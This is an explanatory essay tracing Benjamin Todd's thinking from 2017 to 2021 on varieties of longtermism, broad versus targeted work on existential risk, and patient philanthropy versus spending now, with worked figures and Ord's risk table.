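# Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism and on broad versus targeted work

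## 2017 to early 2020: targeted work, broad work and building capacity

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, and led it for its first ten years. Wiblin, Harris and Todd (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours*, trace the organisation to a talk on choosing a career that Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill gave in Oxford in early 2011. Because 80,000 Hours tells people which problems to work on, Todd had to explain how wanting to help people thousands of years from now should affect the job someone chooses this year. Between 2017 and 2021 he worked out, in articles and interviews, why people who share that aim choose such different jobs.

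This aim is called longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long-term future, over thousands or millions of years. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed his colleague Todd for the organisation's podcast, gave the argument in three premises: the welfare of future people counts for something, there could be vastly more of them than there are people alive now, and some of what we do today could improve their lives in a way we can partly predict. Todd said each premise "could easily be wrong". He accepts the conclusion anyway because he reasons by expected value, multiplying how good an outcome would be by its chance of happening. With so many lives at stake, a fair chance is enough. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd now words the view more mildly, as making future generations "a key moral priority of our time".

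Some philosophers resist longtermism because they think we have reason to make people happy but not to create more happy people. Others doubt that anyone can steer events over centuries. Todd's answer to the second group was to look at specific proposals and see whether they are convincing. These proposals are where longtermists disagree with each other.

Most of the proposals concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of the future's value, such as a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. Todd explains why permanence matters by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse for people alive today, but far worse once future generations count, because nobody comes after it.

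Longtermists also distinguish where civilisation ends up from how soon it gets there. Beckstead (2013), in the philosophy thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, pictures the future as a set of graphs of wealth, technology or happiness over time. A speed-up moves the world along the same curves faster, while a path change (Beckstead's term is "trajectory change") alters the curves, with existential catastrophe as the extreme case. Thomas Edison's light bulb was mostly a speed-up, since somebody else would have invented one later. The US Constitution looks more like a path change, because the men who wrote it could easily have written something different and it is now hard to amend.

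If civilisation could last another 100 million years, nearly all of them about equally good, cutting the risk of early extinction by one percentage point would be worth a million good years in expectation. Bringing all progress forward by a year would add at most about one. These assumptions are crude, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for faster progress to be worth more. Todd reached the same conclusion in 2017. He wrote that discovering a vaccine probably means that people get it earlier, when they would have got it eventually. Faster progress may also bring dangerous technologies sooner, and the world already spends over $1 trillion a year on research and development.

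### Beckstead's distinction

Beckstead's thesis contains a second distinction, which Todd took up, between broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future. Broad attempts, such as improving education for talented young people, rely on "unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects". Targeted attempts aim at something more specific, such as stopping an asteroid. Beckstead treats these as the ends of a spectrum and puts teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in between. In a talk two months later, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) described the choice as one between specific pivotal challenges and humanity's general capacity to meet many possible ones. This wording is closer to how Todd came to use the terms.

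The word "broad" can refer to either of two properties of an intervention. The EA Forum reference entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of causal steps from the number of causal paths. Promoting peace could lower existential risk through many long paths, while handing out bed nets saves lives through one short path. Recruiting people to work only on AI safety, for example, is indirect but not broad, because it takes many steps to reach a single end.

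The usual argument for broad work is historical. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and decides that people in the future should have good long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would have wasted this person's time, while becoming a teacher or resisting political and religious threats to science would have helped. Brian Tomasik similarly argues that an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have guessed wrong about which specific issue would matter centuries later, but might have guessed correctly that world peace and wisdom would matter.

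Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose lecture on charity first drew Todd into this circle, thinks the comparison is misleading because most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since around the middle of the twentieth century. Targeted work can now address specific risks that nobody could have targeted in 1500. This is a good reply for nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for technologies that do not exist yet. Someone planning for those is still partly in the position of the novel reader, though the gap may be decades instead of centuries.

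### The 2017 article

80,000 Hours published the interview *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* in October 2017. Its summary contrasts targeted changes, which matter a great deal in a narrow range of scenarios, with general changes, which help in many. In the same month, Todd argued in *The case for reducing existential risk* (2017), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that civilisation's first priority should be to survive. The full text is on the 80,000 Hours site as *The case for reducing existential risks*. 80,000 Hours has since revised it, and it now cites Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and uses the book's table of risks. The introduction has barely changed, and the AI forecasts come from a 2017 survey.

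Todd also made a case for reducing existential risk that doesn't depend on longtermism. He guessed that $100 billion could cut the risk over the next century by more than one percentage point. With about 10 billion people alive, a one-point cut would save 100 million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. At the time, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a life for around $7,500. Todd admitted that this estimate was far more solid than his. The page also reports Greg Lewis's estimate of roughly $300,000 per life, which is 300 times Todd's. Todd thinks Lewis is too conservative, partly because Lewis puts the chance of extinction this century at 1%, when it may be several times higher. But a risk several times higher would close only a small part of the gap. The rest depends on how much each dollar can reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

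Todd sorted the possible work into three approaches. The first was to address each risk directly. Better disease surveillance would catch pandemics sooner. A carbon tax or better solar panels would slow climate change. Smaller nuclear stockpiles would make accidents less likely and a war more survivable. For AI, computer scientists could study how to keep powerful systems from doing unintended damage. Todd counted only about 20 people working full-time on such research then, and now counts around 1,000.

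The second approach is to make civilisation better at handling any risk, including those nobody has thought of. Todd's main example was improving institutional decision-making. Key decision-makers, often in government, will have to manage these risks as they arise, and researchers had found many ways to improve decisions, but few institutions had adopted them. He also listed disaster shelters, seed vaults and foods that grow without light, which would help survivors rebuild. He rated these below preventing the catastrophe, and noted that shelters would be no use against AI. International coordination was another candidate. Russia and the United States would both be safer if neither had nuclear weapons, but neither wants to disarm first, and better institutions might help them solve this problem.

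Todd's rule was that broad work becomes "more attractive the more uncertain you are", and that resources should move gradually to targeted work as the risks get closer. Under this rule, someone who expects a dangerous engineered virus within ten years should pay for disease surveillance, while someone who cannot name the main threat of the next century does better to improve the governments that will face it. The rule does not settle how much should have moved by any given year, and people who disagree about how close a risk is will apply it differently.

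Todd rejected the broadest kinds of work, education and economic growth, though uncertainty could seem to favour them. Education in the United States already receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year from government, and its effect on existential risk is so diffuse that "you'd have to improve education on a very large scale" to notice any. Some kinds of growth, such as the discovery of new weapons, make things worse. For work on technology, Todd preferred differential technological development, which means trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Ord made a similar argument about funding, estimating that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more money than narrow ones, so even people who disagree about their relative merits should put the next dollar into narrow work. Both arguments count against broad work that is already popular. They apply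 much less to work on institutional decision-making, which Todd described as an area where few people were working.

The third approach was to learn more and build capacity, because "our whole picture of global priorities might be totally wrong". Learning more mainly meant global priorities research, which is work in economics and philosophy to determine which problems matter most. Building capacity could mean saving money or investing in one's own career capital (the skills, connections and credentials that let a person do more good later). Todd thought it was potentially better to build a community of people ready to work on whatever the risks turn out to be. If someone spends a year on one-to-one outreach and finds one other person with relevant expertise, the cause has gone from one worker to two, a return of about 100% a year.

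He had some experience to support the 100% figure. About six of the twenty-odd people at the 2011 talk later made what he considered pretty big changes to their careers, though he also called it the most successful talk he and MacAskill ever gave. The figure is a best case for the early stage. It counts every recruit as pure gain, even one who would have joined anyway. Growth at that rate also cannot last, because doubling every year turns one person into a thousand within a decade, and the people who are easiest to persuade tend to join first.

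AI already looked like the risk with the least spending relative to its size. In the 2017 survey, 350 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median forecast of a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do all work tasks better than humans, and a 75% chance by the end of the century. Their median estimate for an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction, was 5%. Todd multiplied the 75% by the 5% to get about a 4% chance of a major AI disaster.

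This arithmetic is rough because the medians come from separate questions and may not belong to the same people. The answers also depended on the wording. When the survey asked about particular occupations first, the date for a 50% chance moved from about 40 years away to about 90. Todd acknowledged this variation and expected people who earn their living from AI to err on the optimistic side.

Todd compared that 4% with the roughly $10 million a year spent on AI safety research. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites a similar estimate of about $9 million for 2017. Spending is now far higher. Longview Philanthropy, just one adviser to donors, raised its running total for AI risk from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Todd put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the next century at at least about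 0.3%, and spending on nuclear security at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By his estimates, AI carried perhaps ten times the risk and received a hundredth of the money or less. He said he might switch to a different issue if the resources going into existential risks as a whole grew a hundredfold.

In January 2022, Todd still liked how the article argued that the risks were too big to ignore, whether or not the reader is a longtermist. He would have put less emphasis on asteroids and nuclear war, because he had come to think both risks were small.

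### Two camps

By November 2019, when he recorded the key ideas interview, Todd was sorting people as well as projects into categories. He suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that most of what anyone does probably makes no difference in the long run, so longtermists should look for periods when events could go one way or the other and then stay that way for a very long time. Longtermists call such a period a hinge of history.

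People in what Todd called the "targeted existential risk" camp think they can already see some likely hinges. They work on AI safety, catastrophic pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. The other camp had no settled name. Some people jokingly called its members "boring" longtermists because those members think the present is a moment like any other. Todd also mentioned the names "patient" and "broad", as though the two were interchangeable.

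Todd's description of the boring camp combines two separate beliefs, one about how near a hinge is and one about how clear its nature is. A person could be in the camp because they think a hinge may be close but nobody knows which it is, or because they think the hinge is far off, even if its nature is clear. The first person has reason to spend now on work that helps with many dangers. The second has reason to save, a case Todd examined at length later in 2020. The 2017 rule had also combined the two beliefs, because it treats a risk getting closer and getting clearer as one process. Todd separated them in September 2020.

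In the meantime he gave the boring camp most of what had been the second and third approaches of 2017: global priorities research, building up people and money, and broad interventions. He also gave more prominence to preventing conflict between great powers, since so many global problems seemed to him to result from their failure to coordinate. Community building fitted here because he was unsure which problem to target, and a group willing to switch between problems could adapt if the first choice proved wrong. He said that if he were convinced everything depended on AI, 80,000 Hours would probably just build the AI safety community.

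Todd saw the camps as a spectrum. He thought people generally agreed that both sorts of work deserve some effort, and that the only real dispute was over the balance. Wiblin suggested a mixed portfolio, partly to hedge bets. Todd objected to the word "hedging" because it suggests risk aversion. He favored a mix because each approach has diminishing returns and because people learn how good an approach is by trying it.

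They also discussed how much the two approaches could differ in effectiveness. Wiblin pointed out that even ordinary work on US education probably makes people a bit wiser and so benefits the far future somewhat. If that benefit is a hundredth of what a targeted project achieves, the targeted project can be at most a hundred times better. Todd did not dispute the logic, but said a factor of 10,000 would not surprise him, because education is "so undirected at the particular hinges that we think are most important". Neither figure was measured, and Todd's reply assumes that he has identified the right hinges, which many people in the boring camp doubt.

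Wiblin, who was more sceptical, had the impression that Todd was becoming more sympathetic to that camp. He said that improving decisions is hard even within one organisation, and the world has a million of them. A reformer therefore has to choose whose decisions to improve, and the effort "can all be wasted" if the critical moment then arrives somewhere else.

Todd largely agreed. Within the boring camp he was most excited about targeted community building and global priorities research, and 80,000 Hours recommended both "on a slight tier above" the rest. He was less convinced that improving institutions in general was the best use of an extra person, unless that person had an unusual talent for it. The ranking makes sense as an answer to Wiblin, because trained people can move to whichever problem turns out to matter and can use research to choose it, whereas the gains from ten years of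 reforming a civil service stay in that civil service.

Wiblin made an exception for institutions whose importance is clear in advance. Bad relations between the United States and China could throw humanity off course, so building the capacity to improve them looked like a decent bet even without knowing how a conflict might start. Todd said he was most uncertain about broad interventions. He had no strong, concrete suggestions, but this was where he most wanted to see more research, in the hope that somebody would find a really good niche within it.

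## 2020: whether to act now or save for later

The boring camp could also wait. In *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, an 80,000 Hours blog post from August 2020, Todd described people who accept longtermism but doubt that the present is unusually urgent. These patient longtermists expect the crucial moment to come later, and think the main task today is to prepare for it. Urgent longtermists expect influential moments within the next few decades and want to act on them now. Todd did not think patience was a new idea. He called Benjamin Franklin "arguably a patient longtermist" and noted that Robin Hanson was writing about it by 2011.

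Three researchers in Oxford had recently made arguments relevant to whether to act now or save for later. MacAskill argued that we are probably not living at the most influential time in history. The economist Philip Trammell argued for investing money now and giving it away later. Ben Garfinkel criticised the best-known argument that AI risk is urgent. Todd warned that they did not all endorse patient longtermism, and that all three were still unsure how seriously to take it.

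He added that everyone who takes patience seriously would still spend something on today's problems, usually AI safety and other existential risks. He seems to have changed his mind about how much. In the EA Forum copy, Todd wrote that patient longtermists would spend "much less" on these problems than urgent longtermists. That sentence is gone from the 80,000 Hours site, where Todd now writes that it is "not even obvious" they want to spend much less, because working on real problems probably helps a movement grow.

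### The hinge of history

MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, wanted to separate longtermism from the belief that we live at the hinge of history. His impression was that many longtermists gave that belief a probability above 30%. He defined one time as more influential than another if a longtermist would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second, on condition that the recipient spends it on direct work instead of investing it.

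Todd drew three conditions from the post when he explained it to his colleague Arden Koehler. A time is influential if a lot is at stake, people can affect what happens, and they know what to do. (MacAskill treats the last two as one.) If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, they lived at a time that was pivotal but not influential.

MacAskill's main argument starts from how long the future might be. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, we should expect about a million centuries to come. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that this century is the most influential is therefore about one in a million, or one in 100,000 if we count only the first tenth of that span. To get from one in 100,000 to one in ten, we would need evidence about 10,000 times more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is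 false. For a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, that ratio is around three. MacAskill did not see how informal arguments about future technology could be thousands of times stronger than that, especially since people alive during the Reformation or the world wars could have made similar arguments about their own times. He put the chance that this century is the most influential at between 0.1% and 1%.

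Ord disagreed in the comments, mainly about the starting probability. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of one set of values can each happen only once, so he gave earlier centuries a higher probability than later ones. He used a standard rule for events that have not yet occurred, which gives roughly one in 2,000 for a species that has existed for 2,000 centuries. He then argued for counting people instead of centuries. By his figure, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the starting probability to around 5%. Evidence about today's risks could then easily push it above 10%.

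MacAskill replied that Ord's rule gives strange results in other cases. The first human would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even while expecting billions of successors. Ord said he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person does not stop a stronger one from being born, whereas extinction prevents everything that would have come after it. He also thought MacAskill's method ruled out too much, since it would make extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the risks.

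Ord seems to have the stronger argument. Someone who gives Ord's starting point only a 20% chance of being right, and MacAskill's 80%, still begins at about 1%, which is 1,000 times MacAskill's figure of one in 100,000. This shows that the hinge claim is not absurd, but not that it is likely.

MacAskill also had an argument that does not depend on starting probabilities. Most longtermists would want an altruist in 1600 to have passed money on to us instead of spending it on the far future. As MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, educated Europeans then believed that witches could summon storms, and they could have done nothing about the existential risks they faced. People in later centuries will probably know much more than we do. If we have a 60% chance of using a resource well and they have an 80% chance, we should give it to them, other things being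 equal. This argument is persuasive about knowledge but less so about opportunities, because a catastrophe in the meantime would leave nobody to use what had been learned.

Ord's case for acting now is that the modern technologies behind most existential risk have put us in a "time of perils", an expression MacAskill traces to Carl Sagan. Within a few centuries we might become wise enough to control them, or spread to other planets and become harder to wipe out. Todd recommended Ord's *The Precipice* to readers who wanted the alternative to patience. MacAskill thinks high risk alone doesn't justify acting now. If the risk stays high forever, the future is probably short and there is less to save. If it will be even higher later, money spent then may do more good. People today must also be able to reduce the risk unusually cheaply.

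A more specific reason for urgency was the possibility of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In the view MacAskill associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI system learns to improve its own intelligence, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Within days or weeks it could surpass all of humanity combined, and its goals, or those of whoever controls it, would then determine the rest of the future. Todd called this the most prominent argument that AI is urgent to address in the next few decades, so he counted Garfinkel's criticism of it as a point for patience. But someone who rejects the argument may still have other reasons to hurry. AI could become dangerous soon without such a jump, and Garfinkel still thought the field of AI safety should expand.

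### Trammell's case for investing

Trammell thought the debate about the most important century was partly irrelevant to whether to spend now. In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), a podcast interview on becoming a 'patient philanthropist', he said he would still invest even if the next 400 years were all unusually influential, because a donor in year 350 would have far more to spend. The case for spending a lot now depends on this year, or perhaps the next ten years, being much more influential than the years after.

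Todd began with compound growth. US shares had returned over 7% a year for a century, which roughly doubles money every decade and multiplies it about a thousandfold in a hundred years. Patient donors also benefit from other people's impatience. A hundred-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90% of the price of owning it outright, so a patient buyer could get all use of the land after the lease ends for the remaining 10%. Waiting also gives donors time to learn. A philanthropist two centuries ago could not have known to buy bed nets against malaria.

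Robert Wiblin objected that the 7% figure leaves out stock markets that were wiped out, including Russia's. Trammell accepted this and used lower returns in his paper. A government could also seize the fund, or later trustees could use it for something the founder would have hated. Trammell accounts for these risks with a discount rate, which here means the yearly chance that the money stops being useful for its original purpose, including through extinction.

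From this he gets the rule of thumb that patient philanthropists should spend a share of their assets each year equal to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 1%, they would spend 1% and invest the rest. The rule assumes that each doubling of yearly spending does the same amount of extra good, and that the present is a typical time.

The EA Forum post *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the general formula as (rη − r + δ) / η, where r is the interest rate, δ is the discount rate, and η measures how quickly extra spending loses its effect. The rule of thumb assumes that η is 1, which makes the interest rate cancel out. If η were 2, with 5% interest and a 1% discount rate, the right share would be 3%. The answer therefore depends heavily on how fast returns diminish, which is hard to measure for work on the far future.

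The rule's discount rate counts extinction only as a way of losing the money. A 20% chance of extinction over a century adds only about 0.2% a year to that rate, which is easy to misread as meaning that even a very high risk justifies hardly any extra spending. The model accounts separately for the possibility that spending could prevent extinction, through how influential the present is. Someone who agrees with Ord about the danger will mostly disagree with a patient donor about that influence.

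In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell concludes that on standard assumptions patient philanthropists "should invest most of their resources in most circumstances". He was more tentative in the interview. By a rough calculation, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, were spending about 5% of their assets a year. Trammell thought this was a little high, but he saw about a one-in-three chance that within five years he would think he should have recommended saving less.

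### How much the timing changes

In *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) expressed the disagreement as yearly spending rates. Todd, who leaned somewhat towards urgency in September 2020, said that in Trammell's model, someone who thinks the next 100 years are unusually influential would give away a couple of percent of their money each year. A patient longtermist would give perhaps one percentage point less. Someone who thinks the next decade is unusually influential would give something like 10%.

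As an illustration, take a fund of $100 million that earns 5% a year and makes its grants at the start of each year.

| View | Share given each year | Given over ten years | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1% | $12 million | $147 million |
| Next century is special | 2% | $23 million | $133 million |
| Next decade is special | 10% | $79 million | $57 million |

Todd concluded that the choice between giving and investing changes a lot only with very short timelines. This is right about the size of the fund, since the first two donors end the decade with similar amounts, but it is less true of the grants. The patient donor gives about half as much as the donor who believes in a special century, which is a large difference for a charity that depends on those grants. Still, believing in a special decade changes the choice most, which is why it mattered so much when Todd later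 came to expect advanced AI soon.

The same reasoning applies to careers, but less strongly. Koehler wondered how much patience could matter to someone planning the next couple of decades of work, when the disagreement seemed to be about centuries. Todd agreed that it matters less than it first seems. Urgency effectively raises a person's discount rate by a few percentage points, which could change the decision of someone unsure about doing a master's degree or a PhD. Someone who expected the key moment next year should not start a PhD.

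### Which way uncertainty points

Todd suggested that someone unsure between the two views might lean towards patience, because waiting keeps options open. Koehler had the opposite intuition, since waiting looks like the bigger mistake if there is an existential risk now that we could have prevented. Todd conceded the point, calling such a catastrophe "the ultimate loss of optionality", and said he was pretty unsure whether uncertainty is a reason to act now or to wait.

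He then mentioned an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman about discount rates, in the usual sense of how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. With continuous compounding, $100 that arrives in ten years is worth about $90 today at the low rate and $50 at the high one. The average is $70, which corresponds to a single rate of about 3.6%. If the $100 arrives in a hundred years, it is worth $37 at the low rate and about nine cents at the high one. The average is about $18, which corresponds to a rate of only 1.7%. Over long periods the high-rate case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest rate that might be right.

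The same argument applies to a fund that might fail. If the yearly chance of failure is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the fund has about an 18% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance were known to be 4%, the average of the two, the fund would have less than a 2% chance of lasting that long. So when we don't know how safe a long-lived fund is, its chance of surviving is higher than we would calculate from the average failure rate.

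Trammell made a related argument about investment returns. A 50% chance of earning 10% a year and a 50% chance of earning nothing beats a certain 5%, because most of the expected money comes from the lucky case. Over a century, the certain 5% multiplies the fund by about 130, while the gamble multiplies it by nearly 7,000 on average.

Howie Lempel, who interviewed Trammell with Wiblin, pointed out that an extra dollar may do less good in those lucky worlds, because the fund is already so rich. This is a serious problem for the argument, because if each doubling of the money does the same amount of good, as in Trammell's rule of thumb, the gamble is worth slightly less than the steady 5%. Trammell answered that his model allows for diminishing returns, and that nobody knows how quickly they set in. Lempel added that diminishing returns would matter little if the fund were only a small part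 of the money going to a problem.

None of this answers Koehler. Weitzman's argument is a reason to give more weight to distant benefits, and most of the benefit of preventing extinction is distant, so it also strengthens the case for working on today's risks. It favours waiting only if the opportunity will still be there later.

### What a patient longtermist would do

Todd listed four options for someone convinced by the case for patience. The first was to build a movement that will last and keep growing, such as effective altruism or perhaps a campaign for the political representation of future generations. Koehler doubted that people in such a campaign would notice influential moments when they came. Todd agreed that people watching for them would be ideal, but thought a broader campaign might lead some of its members to that narrower work.

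The second was global priorities research, to find out what the influential moments will be. Trammell thought economics was especially short of people to do this, because few economics students realised they could apply its tools to longtermist questions. The third was what Todd called earning to save, which means taking a well-paid job and investing the money in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charity. Trammell had done this with all his charitable money since high school. A donor could also leave the money in a trust to be given away after their death.

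The fourth was career capital that helps with any of the other three. Todd used to think that patient longtermists should build transferable skills, because they don't know what the key moments will be. By September 2020 he thought this was a mistake, because patient longtermists already know which kinds of work they want to do. Specialist training for global priorities research, for example, may suit them well. Wiblin noted that career capital, unlike money, is lost when the person who has it dies.

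*Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) returned to the question of saving that November. Koehler asked whether it would be better to invest money for the next 300 years than to spend it on global priorities research. Todd put movement building and research first. The whole reason to build a movement, he said, was that it should bring higher returns than the stock market. Once people had taken those opportunities, saving might well be the best use of extra money. Trammell also counted movement building as investment, but only if the recruits are willing to wait too, because a patient donor gains little if they all spend everything the next year.

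In November Todd also described how the community's main shortage had changed. Around 2012 it had interested people but almost no money, and 80,000 Hours paid its staff about £15,000 a year. Then Open Philanthropy, a foundation with billions of dollars, and other wealthy donors arrived, and the community was short of people instead. By 2020 he thought it was short of particular skills, such as technical AI safety research, and of managers who could train newcomers. Money cannot quickly make someone care about AI risk or become good at researching it. But Todd agreed with Koehler that this matters much less to people who are happy to wait, because over decades money can pay for training and recruitment.

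It was therefore hard to say whether the community was too patient or too urgent. In September Todd had pointed out that the community was already saving a great deal, since Open Philanthropy had not spent most of its money and many of 80,000 Hours' readers were young people still building their careers. He thought it might be neglecting the patient view a little, but was not at all sure.

In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd recalled that in 2015 he had seen funding grow faster than the number of people, and that he later wondered whether the trend was reversing. By July 2021, high investment returns and the creation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had shifted the balance back towards funding. In the Forum copy, he judged the surplus of funding to be larger than in 2015, in absolute terms and relative to the number of people. An urgent longtermist could see this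 as money that should already have been spent, while a patient one could see it as a good start on saving. FTX collapsed in 2022, wiping out part of the wealth behind that estimate. A patient fund would avoid depending so heavily on one young company, but it would have to avoid such losses for centuries.

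## 2020 to 2021: four varieties of longtermism and the shortfall in broad work

In his September 2020 conversation with Koehler, Todd separated the question of when a hinge of history occurs from the question of what we know about it. The conversation was informal, and Wiblin told listeners beforehand that Todd's views were not official 80,000 Hours positions.

Todd assumed that longtermists should look for path changes rather than speed-ups. He explained to Koehler and colleagues that longtermists then differ in how they answer up to three questions. Will the most influential moments come in the next few decades? If so, do we know what they are? And if we do, are they existential risks or some other kind of path change?

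| Variety | Are the moments soon? | Do we know what they are? | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | No, or no more than later | Not yet | Building a movement, research, saving |
| Broad (urgent) | Yes | No | Reducing risk factors, such as war between great powers |
| Targeted on existential risk | Yes | Yes, existential risks | AI safety, pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change |
| Targeted on other path changes | Yes | Yes, other lasting changes | Influencing which values advanced AI locks in |

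Koehler asked whether the other varieties could be subdivided too. Todd said broad longtermism could not be split by type of moment, because its supporters don't know which type to expect. Patient longtermists might differ in how much they know about the distant moments they are preparing for, but he doubted that many would claim to know much.

AI appears in two rows of the table. An AI disaster could be an existential catastrophe. The design of advanced AI might also fix a set of values in place for a very long time, and some of the possible results would be only slightly worse than others. Todd imagined that one way of handling AI might secure 80% of the future's possible value and a slightly worse way might secure 79%. He thought this last variety was the least popular of the four, and that AI was the best-supported reason for holding it.

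In expected value, moving a surviving civilisation from 79% to 80% is about as good as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but it is hard to know how to do it. Everyone can recognise extinction as a loss. It is much harder to tell which AI design leads to a slightly better future, or whether the difference would last. A later paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. In Todd's example, likely futures are not split this way.

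Todd sympathized most with the existential risk variety, followed by patience, and gave a little credence to the other two. He didn't think one variety had to be correct and the rest wrong, and he wanted 80,000 Hours' readers to pursue all four.

### Urgency without a known danger

Todd called broad longtermism a "slightly odd position", and Koehler asked how anyone could hold it. MacAskill counts a time as influential only if people know what to do, so someone who can't name the opportunities should apparently wait. Todd replied that the stakes and our ability to affect events might be high enough to outweigh the missing knowledge. Koehler suggested that people could stay alert and recognise the moments as they arrived, but Todd thought that sounded more like patience.

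His reply is incomplete, because high stakes don't help someone who has no idea what to do. A broad longtermist has to know which conditions make many dangers worse. Todd's example of such a risk factor was again war between great powers.

Suppose, for illustration, that five dangers each carry a 2% chance of ending civilisation this century, for a total of roughly 10%. A targeted project that halves one of them removes one percentage point of risk, and so does a broad project that reduces all five by a tenth. Now suppose that one danger accounts for six of the ten points, and we know which. Halving that one removes three points, three times as much as the broad project. So the case for broad work depends on how evenly the risk is spread, as well as on how much we know.

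### Ord's risk table

Todd thought Ord came close to the broad position in *The Precipice*, but only "if you put AI to one side". Ord's estimates of how likely each danger is to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years show why.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other known risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
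| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All existential risk | 1 in 6 |

If we simply add the separate figures, AI makes up slightly more than half of the total and unforeseen risks about 18%. Without AI, the unforeseen share rises to 37%, the same as that of engineered pandemics. Someone who accepts these figures therefore has AI as the one target that stands out, and after that a good reason to prepare for unforeseen risks.

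In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that we then lose control of our future at 20%. Together these give his figure of about 10% for AI risk. He also estimated that great-power war adds more than a percentage point to total existential risk, which is over ten times his figure for climate change. Eliminating the risk from war would therefore reduce total risk by about as much as cutting his AI risk by a tenth. A broad longtermist who uses these numbers to argue that preventing such wars can compete with AI safety work has to believe that preventing them is fairly tractable.

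Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high, AI would be no more dangerous than the unforeseen risks, and the case for broad work would look much stronger. A researcher posting as MichaelA wrote in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that even this margin seemed surprisingly narrow for such a topic. He was also unsure whether "unaligned AI" included deliberate misuse of AI systems that follow instructions.

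Weiler and colleagues (2022) went further in *A critique of The Precipice*. They saw no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead, and doubted that expert judgement could make up for the lack of data on events that have never happened. They recommended investing in resilience before addressing specific risks. By resilience they meant the food, water, shelter, energy and stored knowledge that would let some people survive a disaster and rebuild. This kind of broad work doesn't require identifying specific dangers, but it helps only if there are survivors. Todd had noted in 2017 that shelters would be no use against AI, the largest risk in Ord's table.

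### Broad is not the same as patient

Todd said people confused the broad and patient varieties more often than any others. Broad longtermists want work that reduces risk now, or otherwise helps society through the next few decades. Patient longtermists mostly want to make future altruists more capable. Both groups like global priorities research, though it loses its appeal for someone who thinks time is very short, because research takes years to produce results.

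MichaelA's post shows how easily the two are confused. He suggested that Ord's high estimates for unforeseen and other risks might justify more emphasis on three "broad" approaches: global priorities research, building effective altruism and improving institutional decision-making. In Todd's scheme, movement building is mainly a patient priority, and of the three approaches, only improving institutions clearly fits what Todd meant by broad work.

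The confusion also leads to bad career advice. Todd no longer thought that patient longtermists needed transferable skills, but he thought broad longtermists had more reason to want them, because they may have to recognise the key moment during their own careers and switch to working on it. He had in mind the civil service or journalism, where someone can work on many issues, more than management consulting. Koehler objected that a broad longtermist could also specialise in preventing great-power conflict. Todd agreed, because that narrow expertise would have broad benefits.

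He compared specialising in today's top problem with remaining a generalist by considering two possibilities. In 20 years, either today's problem is still the most pressing or a new one, which 80,000 Hours calls "cause X", has overtaken it. Suppose a specialist achieves twice as much as a generalist on today's problem but half as much on cause X. If the two problems are equally pressing, specialising is better if today's problem has more than a one-in-three chance of staying on top. If cause X would be three times as pressing, that chance has to exceed 60%.

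Todd didn't put numbers on any of this and was unsure which kind of skill people should prefer in general. He thought that many of the highest-impact jobs eventually require specialist skills, and that anyone who needs both kinds should start with the transferable ones, because they can still switch. He also pointed out that a community can diversify in a way one person can't. He thought ten thousand experts in different fields would be more useful than "10,000 McKinsey consultants".

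### Growth, and what remains if longtermism is wrong

Koehler suggested that economic growth might count as broad work, because a richer and better-educated society might cope better with whatever happens. Todd, who had rejected growth in 2017, now found it harder to classify. Growth is a speed-up, which would leave it outside all four varieties, but it might also get civilisation through a dangerous period faster.

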